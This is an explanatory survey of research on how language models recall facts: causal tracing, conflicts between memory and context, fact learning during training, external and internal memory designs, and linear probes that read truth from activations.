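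Saynova and colleagues applied their filters to the 1,209 facts that much of the earlier work on GPT-2 XL relied on. They flagged 510 as probably resting on heuristics, 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. For example, the model completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy". In another check, about 365 facts had subjects that were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised them, and the filters had already flagged roughly half of these. About 478 of the 1,209 facts passed both checks.

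A flag shows that a shortcut would have led to the same answer, but the model may not have taken it. The count also leaves out plain guesses, which PrISM can't detect here because the collection has only one wording per fact. Some test items were faulty. Eight contained the word "not", including one with "medicine" as the correct answer for the field in which a medical association does *not* have expertise.

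### What differs inside the model

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing, which restores one activation at a time after noise has hidden the subject, on 1,000 examples of each scenario. Only exact recall produced the peak Meng and colleagues described, in the middle MLP sublayers at the last token of the subject. In guesswork and ordinary language modelling, the decisive activations were in the late layers at the last position of the prompt. Heuristic recall had no clear peak.

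When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three factual scenarios in equal parts, the familiar peak reappeared, although two-thirds of the examples came from sets without it. An average can therefore suggest that a model generally retrieves facts when only a minority of its answers show the pattern. They say the earlier studies could not have detected this problem, but don't claim that it occurred in them.

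Blocking attention gave a more graded result. When the last position of GPT-2 XL could not attend to the subject, the probability of the predicted word fell by about 80% in exact recall, 40% in guesswork and 7% in ordinary language modelling. Geva and colleagues had reported a drop of up to 60% on facts not sorted into these categories, which would fit a mixture of recall and guessing. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt instead lowered the probability by about 50% in both guesswork and ordinary language modelling, and had less effect on exact recall.

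Heuristic recall is harder to interpret. Blocking the subject didn't lower the answer's probability overall, and it raised the probability of answers that came from the wording. That makes sense, because when the wording leads the model to give "Canada" as the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair, the answer doesn't depend on the name. But answers based on a name must depend on it, and their probability fell only slightly. Possibly the cue had already moved from the name to the following words before the layers that the experiment blocked, but Saynova and colleagues leave the question open.

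They also tested whether a small neural network with 50 neurons could identify the scenario from the tracing results alone. It was right 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it correctly classified 227 of 250 examples of ordinary language modelling and 180 of 250 examples of exact recall. It labelled 52 of the other 70 exact recall examples as heuristic recall. Guesswork was the hardest to identify, with 138 correct and most of the rest labelled as heuristic recall or ordinary language modelling.

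### How well the evidence holds up

The four sets differ in more than the process that produced the answer. The subjects are fairly well known in exact recall, obscure in guesswork and invented in heuristic recall. The peak at the end of the subject might therefore partly show that the name appeared in the model's training data, regardless of which fact the prompt asks about. Ruling this out would require comparing recalled and guessed answers about the same people.

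The filters also miss cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that none of the filters accounted for. Some have an obvious cause, as when the model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. The exact recall set may contain similar cases, although requiring popular subjects should limit their number. When Saynova and colleagues chose examples with low probabilities, the late layers at the last position mattered more.

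GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 are old models, and all the factual prompts were short English sentences that began with the subject. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer models. The large tracing studies since then, by Choe and colleagues and by Hochman and colleagues, again used correct answers without separating out the guesses. Choe and colleagues' results also suggest that PrISM's marker of recall may not apply to every model, because in the Qwen family early attention at the subject sometimes mattered more than the MLP sublayers.

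*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for newer models. It compares how often three models give the answer that fits a public figure when they see the person's real name and when they see invented control names. If the invented name carries the same cues, the difference estimates what memory adds, even for someone like Lindgren, whose name and birthplace suggest the same answer. The models recognised nearly all the public figures, including those in the least-viewed third. They also usually matched a slightly misspelled name to the right person, so what they have stored about these people is not tied to one exact spelling.

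### When the prompt contradicts memory

Recall can also compete with copying from the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts that first stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. They paired each country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 models and Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public.

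The models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in the training text. They copied a prominent wrong capital such as Beijing less often than an obscure one such as Palikir. Larger models relied on memory more, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues then looked for parts of the model that influence whether it gives the memorised answer or copies one from the prompt. One of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B strongly promoted the memorised capital. When they multiplied its contribution by −0.7, the share of answers copied from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised memorised answers only to 50%. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the result shows that the head can influence the answer, but not that the capitals are stored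 there.

The same change did not work on other kinds of facts, such as who makes a product. It made both memorised and copied answers rarer and invalid ones more common. The head mainly promoted geographical words, which would explain why it did not control the choice between memory and text for every kind of fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the broader finding that changing the strength of certain attention heads shifts the balance between true and false completions.

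*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. The effect of a country's frequency appeared in 17 of the models but disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. These two may have been trained on so much text that even rarely mentioned countries are well stored, or the measure of frequency may not match their training data, which is not public.

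The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never ranked the memorised capital above the false one when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country). The largest such swing is given as 80 percentage points in the paper's abstract, but as 95 in its detailed comparison of all 31 models. The swing was only 7 to 16 points for GPT-2 models, so newer models have not become less sensitive to wording.

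Qwen3-14B had the same weights and was given the same false statement in both cases, so a low rate of memorised answers doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. A low rate can still mean that the fact is missing. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked the questions without any false statement, some of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test, so on those questions there was no memory for the prompt to override.

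Other changes to the prompt had large but inconsistent effects. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised copying in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one Ministral-3 model. Adding a fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim increased copying in all 31 models. Further training after pretraining shifted one version of Ministral-3 towards answering from memory and Qwen3 away from it. Fouilhé and colleagues used bare prompts without chat formatting and allowed only ten tokens for written answers, so models built for long reasoning could not work in their usual way.

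Copying the false answer isn't always a mistake. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names the wrong director of a film. The model should repeat the error if the user asks what the document says, but not if the user asks for the model's own knowledge. The question-and-answer prompt about Poland doesn't make clear which is being asked for, and some of the swing may come from models resolving that ambiguity differently. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the context and a model's stored knowledge hardly affected performance on tasks that need little of that knowledge, but substantially impaired it on tasks that need a lot.

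*MemoReason* (2026) describes work from 2024 by Tighidet and colleagues, who could predict from a model's activations whether it was using memory or the prompt.

### Why the boundary is graded

Recall is separable from ordinary continuation in that a recalled answer depends much more on the subject than the next word of a typical sentence does. The difference between 80% and 7% is too large to dismiss, even with imperfect examples. The evidence for separating recall from guessing is weaker, because guesses also depended on the subject, about half as strongly, and a classifier with full tracing results still mistook a fifth of GPT-2 XL's recalled answers for heuristic ones.

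Better filters might reduce such errors but would not remove them, because one answer can have several causes whose effects on the scores add up. Suppose the sound of Lindgren's name raises the score of "Sweden" by two points relative to "Denmark", and the stored fact raises it by another three. The name alone would make "Sweden" about 7 times as probable as "Denmark", the fact alone about 20 times, and the two together about 150 times. Either would have been enough to put "Sweden" ahead, so the answer has no single correct label, and a researcher can only measure how much each cause contributes.

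The processes also share parts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that when GPT-2 small recalls a capital, one attention head carries the country's name to the last position. The same head is also active in tasks that can be done from the prompt alone. Another head used for capitals is more specialised, because its own weights partly map countries to their capitals.

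Recall and continuation can alternate within one answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the logit lens to read the top prediction after each layer of four models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", and later layers replaced almost 80% of these. In factual answers several tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest. Once the model has produced "New", "York" is close to an ordinary continuation.

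Stored facts vary in strength. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared questions that use different names for the same entity. Accuracy depended both on how common the name was and on how common the entity was under all its names. So a model doesn't store a separate fact for each name, but it recalls the fact better from some names than from others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* distinguishes how often a fact appeared in the training text from how stable it was there. For example, the name of a current prime minister may appear very often and still compete with the names of earlier ones.

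Even a reliable measure of recall would not show whether an answer is true. Some false answers draw on strong associations with the subject, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models produce these through nearly the same internal process as correct answers.

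## Whether facts can be stored apart from language ability

A language model uses some of the same parts to recall facts and to continue sentences. If facts and language ability are also stored in the same weights, a developer can't remove or replace the facts without disrupting the language ability. If they are stored separately, a small model might write well while storing very few facts. The first evidence comes from training, because a model acquires the two at different times.

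### General statistics come before individual facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies so that they could tell exactly when a model had learned a fact. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current location. A program wrote each biography by choosing a sentence template for every attribute, filling in the details and shuffling the sentences. A model couldn't infer one attribute from another, such as someone's employer from their birthplace. The test biographies used wordings that the model had never seen with that person, so repeating a familiar string wouldn't help.

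They measured the training penalty on the attributes alone and compared it with a baseline, the lowest penalty a model can reach if it has learned only how common each value is. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, such a model would give each one a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of about 4.6. Any model with a lower penalty must have learned something about individual people.

The standard model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters. It reached the baseline very early in training and stayed on this plateau for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It started to learn who was born where only after the plateau. Until then, it could put the right kind of word in every gap, but it was only guessing for any given person, much as BERT often did in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Fluent completion therefore came before recall and didn't depend on it, although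 the language in these biographies was much simpler than ordinary prose.

The model's attention to names increased during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch using attention patterns saved from the earlier model at different stages. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the earlier model was then attending to words such as "native of" and too little to the name. The route from a name to its attributes, which the tracing studies found in finished models, therefore seems to form before the model learns most of the facts.

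This order can also speed up learning. When the researchers trained a model on a small group of people first and then on everyone, it recalled more facts than a model trained on everyone from the start. The mechanism it developed for recalling facts about the first group presumably worked for the others too.

During the plateau, a model's predictions for people outside its training data followed the overall frequencies, which was the best it could do. Once it could recall the people in its training data, it also began to hallucinate, giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. On average, it was less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data.

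Zucchet and colleagues then trained the models further (fine-tuning) on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred training steps, performance on the original people had collapsed, and the models had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop.

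The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a single MLP with no attention showed much the same collapse on a toy version of the task. The new facts therefore seem to damage the key-value pairs that hold the old facts, while leaving the retrieval mechanism intact. This is evidence that facts are partly separate from the mechanism that retrieves them, but that they are not stored separately from one another.

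### Larger models gain facts faster than grammar

If language ability needs fewer weights than facts do, it should improve less as models grow. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, compared 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Their language tests covered word senses, grammar and sentence meaning, and their main factual test was trivia questions without source text. Factual scores rose about twice as steeply as language scores with the logarithm of model size (slopes of 0.059 and 0.029). Size explained 81% of the variation in factual scores but only about half of the variation in language scores.

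The comparison is limited because most of the language tests offer two options, so guessing would score about 0.5. This leaves language scores less room to vary than factual scores. The smallest model scored only 0.57 on language, which is hardly evidence of linguistic competence. Factual scores also don't depend on size alone. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.43 on facts, below the 0.48 of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, so the training data probably matters a lot.

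A model's size also probably limits how many facts it can store. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters could hold about 250 megabytes of facts, however much text its developers trained it on. Grammar and common word meanings recur in every document, but most facts about a minor politician are useful only in text about that politician.

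### Removing memorised material from a trained model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from a trained model without listing the passages to remove. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the training penalty bends upwards when the weights change slightly in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is very high in a few directions, because a small change can make the model unable to reproduce it. Those directions differ from one passage to the next, so when curvature is averaged over a large sample of text, it is almost zero in each of them but stays high in directions that matter for many kinds of text.

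To find them, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and split each weight matrix W into pieces:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each vⱼ is a pattern in the activations that enter the matrix, and μⱼ measures how strong the pattern is across the sample. Each uᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's output, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the penalty is to it. The product λᵢμⱼ estimates the curvature of the piece. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They did this in three MLP sublayers of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data.

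The model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. Exact recitation of famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the method, fell to 16.1%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
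| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find answers in a text but was worse at recalling them from memory, so its understanding of the questions was mostly intact. This is a dissociation between recall and comprehension, although most factual answers also survived. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city.

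Deleting the pieces harmed arithmetic even more than factual recall, so the pieces were not specific to facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that both tasks rely on narrowly used weights, but they can't say whether these weights hold memorised sums or a precise method for calculating.

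The model also became somewhat worse at general prediction. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text. Some of that rise may come from lost facts rather than lost fluency, because ordinary text contains many names and dates. Merullo and colleagues also warn that further training may bring back deleted memories.

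### Training a model to look facts up

Keeping facts out of a model's weights may be easier than removing them later. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues built models that get many of their facts from a database. They described this work in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), published in 2026 as *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

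They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents and then trained a smaller model to mark the rest of a 3-billion-token collection of Wikipedia text. For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the marked text contains a query such as (Napoleon, birthplace), followed by the value, Ajaccio, and then the original sentence. The marked facts formed a database of 54.6 million triples.

During training, the model reads the values but receives no penalty for failing to predict them. The loss is

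L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum leaves out every token that belongs to a retrieved value. The model therefore has to learn when to write a query, what to ask for and how to use the result, but has little reason to memorise "Ajaccio". When the finished model writes a query, other software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text, and the model carries on writing.

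The successor, *Co-LMLM*, replaces the written query with an activation. The model outputs a single marker token, and software compares the model's activation at that position with a stored vector for each fact, then returns the text of the best match. A fact can be any short span of text, not only a triple. The Wikipedia index has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that includes other web pages has 2.2 billion.

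Both teams compared their models with standard models of the same size trained on the same text, and also tested their own models with the lookup disabled. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. T-REx is a set of fill-in-the-blank facts from LAMA, PopQA contains questions about lesser-known subjects, and SimpleQA contains deliberately difficult factual questions.

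| Model and test | Standard model | With lookup | Lookup disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (382M), FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues (382M), T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| *Co-LMLM* (360M), FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| *Co-LMLM* (360M), T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| *Co-LMLM* (360M), PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| *Co-LMLM* (360M), SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |

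On FactScore, the 382-million-parameter model scored close to Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0 and is about 18 times as large. A version of *Co-LMLM* trained on more text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without its index it scored only 0.5, so the result doesn't show that the small model itself knows more than Claude.

The large drops on PopQA and SimpleQA after disabling the lookup are limited evidence that training kept facts out of the weights, because the standard models also did badly on these tests and so had few of the facts in their weights. T-REx gives better evidence. The standard models did fairly well on it, and the lookup models scored 13 to 19 points lower than them when the lookup was disabled. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on questions and answers about invented authors. With ordinary training, the loss on the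 answers fell quickly, as it would if the model were memorising them. When the answers were left out of the training loss, the loss measured on them stayed high.

Without the database, the first model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements correctly, so its weights held some facts or at least allowed some correct guesses. Both lookup designs matched the standard models on general tests of language understanding. At least at this size, a model can therefore do without many of its facts and lose little measurable language ability.

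Deleting a fact is also much simpler than in an ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for 10 of 200 fictional authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one that had never learned about those 10, and the edited model's general performance didn't suffer. On the same task, the leading method for removing facts from an ordinary model's weights reduced general performance.

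Most of the added work is in preparing the training text and searching the database. Deciding when to search is also difficult. Forcing the *Co-LMLM* model to search before answering raised its scores by as much as 9.3 points, so it had sometimes failed to look up available facts. On PopQA, most errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and few from misusing a correct one. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which describes a related design, warns that more entries compete for each query as the store grows. But when the *Co-LMLM* index grew ninefold with mostly irrelevant entries, the model's perplexity on simple encyclopedia articles rose only slightly.

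### Memory inside the model

Developers can also set aside part of the weights for storage. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek added a large table called Engram to a transformer. Each row is a vector of numbers learned during training, rather than text or a triple. Short strings of tokens determine which rows the model uses.

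At each position, the software takes the last two tokens and the last three, such as "Princess of Wales". It ignores differences such as capital letters. There are far too many possible strings for each to have its own row, so eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas, turn each string into eight row numbers. Two strings may share one row by accident but are unlikely to share all eight. The model joins the vectors from these rows into one vector, e, and computes a gate:

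α = σ(h · k / √d), where k = Wₖe.

Here h is the current activation, d is the number of entries in h, and Wₖ is a trained matrix. The model rescales h and k before comparing them, and σ converts the result to a number α between 0 and 1. If the stored vector suits the context, α is close to 1 and the model adds most of the vector to the residual stream. α can be close to 0 when the string means something else in this context, and the model then adds very little of the vector.

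The gate opened strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also at the end of "By the way". Like the key-value pairs that Geva and colleagues examined, the table holds both stock phrases and information about people and places. It separates fixed local patterns, only some of which are facts, from computation.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP sublayer consists of many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few per token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55.

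Scores improved least on rare facts, rising only from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA. Trivia scores rose from 48.8 to 50.7, while scores on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 50.9 to 55.9 and on competition mathematics from 28.3 to 30.7. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 57.4 to 60.4. The abstract reports this gain as 3.4 points, but the detailed results show 3.0. A larger table of 18.5 billion parameters raised the PopQA score to 21.2.

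Reasoning may improve because the early layers have less to compute. An ordinary model needs several layers to combine the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person, and Engram can supply much of that representation in the second layer. Activations in Engram's layer 5 were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without a table. Cheng and colleagues also found that storing a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics chip slowed text generation by at most 2.8%.

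The researchers also switched off the table in the finished model. The model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, and they concluded that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. Another explanation is that the table mostly identifies the subject, and that later layers can't retrieve the fact without that identification. The table's keys are two or three tokens long, which is usually too short to contain both a person's name and the relation in question. The model was also never trained to work without the table, so the losses could overstate the table's contribution.

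Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, organised storage by topic instead. They grouped 3.2 billion documents into nested clusters and gave each cluster its own block of extra MLP weights, trained only on that cluster's documents. For each question, their system loads the blocks for the closest clusters alongside a small model that is always active. The system is related to the memory layers of Berges and colleagues (2024), which add large trainable key-value stores to some of a transformer's layers.

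A model with 1.4 billion parameters could load blocks containing another 153 million from a bank of 21.1 billion. To test whether the blocks' content mattered, and not just their size, Pouransari and colleagues compared them with a block of equal size that was the same for every question. Choosing blocks by topic raised the average score on tests of specific knowledge from 51.3% to 54.9%, but the average on tests of common knowledge rose only from 64.4% to 64.5%. The memory helped mainly with less common material. On the atomic numbers of the rarest chemical elements, accuracy rose from 17% without any memory to 83% with it.

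Blocking the most relevant sixteenth of the bank reduced a smaller model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. Facts about one topic can thus be stored largely in one identifiable part of the weights if developers train the model that way from the start of its memory training, but ordinary training does not assign facts to identifiable parts.

### What has to stay in the main weights

All of these designs leave some knowledge in the language model. In the example about Napoleon, Zhao and colleagues moved the date, the place and his mother's name to the database but left in the weights the knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere. Without that knowledge, the model would have no basis for querying the database for a birthplace. It also needs the concept of an island to write sensibly about Corsica. If the definition of an island were stored in the database, the model would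 still need the meanings of the words in that definition.

The line between fact and language is partly a choice. In both lookup designs, a larger language model marked which spans were facts, using its own knowledge of the world. Triples suit birthplaces and employers much better than the causes of a war, and Zhao and colleagues say that it remains difficult to move anything beyond facts about single entities out of the model. Their largest model had only 382 million parameters, so it is unknown whether a model capable of long reasoning could do without as many stored facts.

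There is also a limit to how much lookup can replace computation. With total size fixed, Cheng and colleagues got the best predictions when they gave Engram 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and predictions worsened as they moved more of that budget from the experts to the table. Pouransari and colleagues found that their smallest model did better on both common and specific knowledge when they trained it normally for 1.1 trillion tokens before adding the memory than when they trained the two together from the beginning, with the same total amount of text.

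## How probes read truth and correctness from activations

Researchers usually examine a model's activations to find out what facts it has stored, because ordinary training does not put each fact in a known part of the weights. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the activations the model computes while processing it. If a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth.

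### How to build a probe

The researcher first collects texts with known labels, such as a thousand statements about cities, half of them true. The researcher then runs the model on each text and saves one activation, usually from the last token at a middle or later layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Finally, the researcher fits a classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations and tests it on facts not used in the fitting.

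The simplest classifier needs only two averages. Suppose that activations have two entries and that four statements produce these:

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (4, 2) |
| Tokyo is in Japan | True | (2, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (2, 1) |
| Tokyo is in France | False | (0, 1) |

The mean is (3, 2) for the true statements and (1, 1) for the false ones. The difference between the means, w = (2, 1), is the direction that leads from false to true, and the point halfway between them is m = (2, 1.5). The score of a new activation h is

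score(h) = (h − m) · w.

If "Madrid is in Spain" produces the activation (3, 1), its score is (1, −0.5) · (2, 1) = 1.5. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

Another common method, logistic regression, learns w and a constant b and computes σ(w · h + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. Both methods are linear, because they only multiply each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that researchers prefer linear probes because they recover only what the activations already encode in linear form, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the target itself. A large enough probe might learn facts about cities from its own training examples, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model.

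Most studies report a probe's performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three correct answers score 4, 2 and 1, and two wrong answers score 3 and 0. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in four, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses between "true" and "false".

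Simple probes often do as well as complex ones by this measure. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four hallucination benchmarks. A linear probe on one middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000, and probes with several layers rarely improved on that by more than 0.01.

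Papers often describe all such results as a model "knowing" something, but the probes can have quite different targets.

| What the probe predicts | What the model has processed |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | A statement that someone else wrote |
| Whether the model's answer is correct | A question and the model's own answer |
| Whether the model will answer correctly | Only a question, or only a name |
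| What the answer is | A question or a name |

### Whether a statement is true

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science, most of them made from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with 34, another element's atomic number. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't rely on facts learned from other statements about the same topic.

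The probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, at the best of the five layers tested in each model. Giving OPT a few labelled examples and asking it to judge the statements worked only slightly better than guessing. The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, so these results alone don't show that the information is encoded linearly.

They also compared the probe with the probability that OPT gave to each sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" over 10,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", perhaps because the first is a familiar phrase and the second is longer. The probe gave the false sentence a score of 0.03 and the true one 0.62. But it also gave a very low score to the true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player.

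The title overstates what this experiment could show, since nearly all the false statements came from tables and the model wasn't lying. Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 statements that OPT had written itself. The probe scored too many of these plausible sentences as true, so its accuracy was at most 64%, even though its AUROC reached 0.76. Choosing a better cut-off with 30% of the statements raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

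Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves an activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

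A linear probe turns the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training looks for the direction that minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Giving 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two values of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which in the first example gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes".

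The loss is the same if every answer is reversed, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the method using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Across ten datasets and five models, its accuracy averaged 71.2%. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one answer, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. Most of the datasets concerned sentiment, topics or inferences from a text, so the averages provide little evidence about stored facts.

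Consistency under negation is also a weak definition of truth, because any property that one version of a statement has and the other lacks could satisfy the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent such property may not be knowledge.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled data but used much simpler statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They tested three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To choose where to read the activations, they first swapped individual activations between this statement and the same statement about Toronto. Swaps at the end of the statement, including at its full stop, affected whether the model then labelled it as true, which suggested that the model had gathered information about the whole statement there.

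In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, and a direction learned from one subject often distinguished true from false statements about another. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. These subjects share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have learned something more general than words about numbers.

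That general property might still be how likely the text is, which matters for whether recall differs from completion. Marks and Tegmark tested this possibility in two ways. They included negated statements, in which a likely ending can make the sentence false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some of the sets in which true statements tend to be less likely. The activations therefore contain information that correlates with truth and isn't just the probability of the text.

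A direction can still represent something narrower than truth, and Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as one possibility. Beijing and China are just as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China" as in "Beijing is in China", but only the second statement is true. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for plain and negated city statements were nearly at right angles, so a probe for one would be almost useless for the other. A probe trained on both kinds of statement worked better on new subjects.

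Marks and Tegmark also added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then checked whether the model classified the statements differently. They measured the change as a share of the model's normal difference in confidence between true and false statements.

| Source of the direction (13-billion-parameter model) | False statements made to look true | True statements made to look false |
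|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of means | 85% | 97% |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 33% | 52% |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 70% | 54% |

The model seems to use something along the first direction when it judges statements. But the direction for likely text, which is a poor guide to truth, also had a large effect. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the test statements, which were about Spanish words, so this experiment couldn't separate the two well. Two probes can be about equally accurate but have very different effects on the model, as the first two rows show.

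A truth direction may help a model predict the next token. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a false statement changes what is likely to follow. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a text may go on to say that this is an old misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on a single-layer transformer in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In their training data, true statements tended to appear together, and so did false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it developed a direction that separated true from false, which improved its predictions of later tokens.

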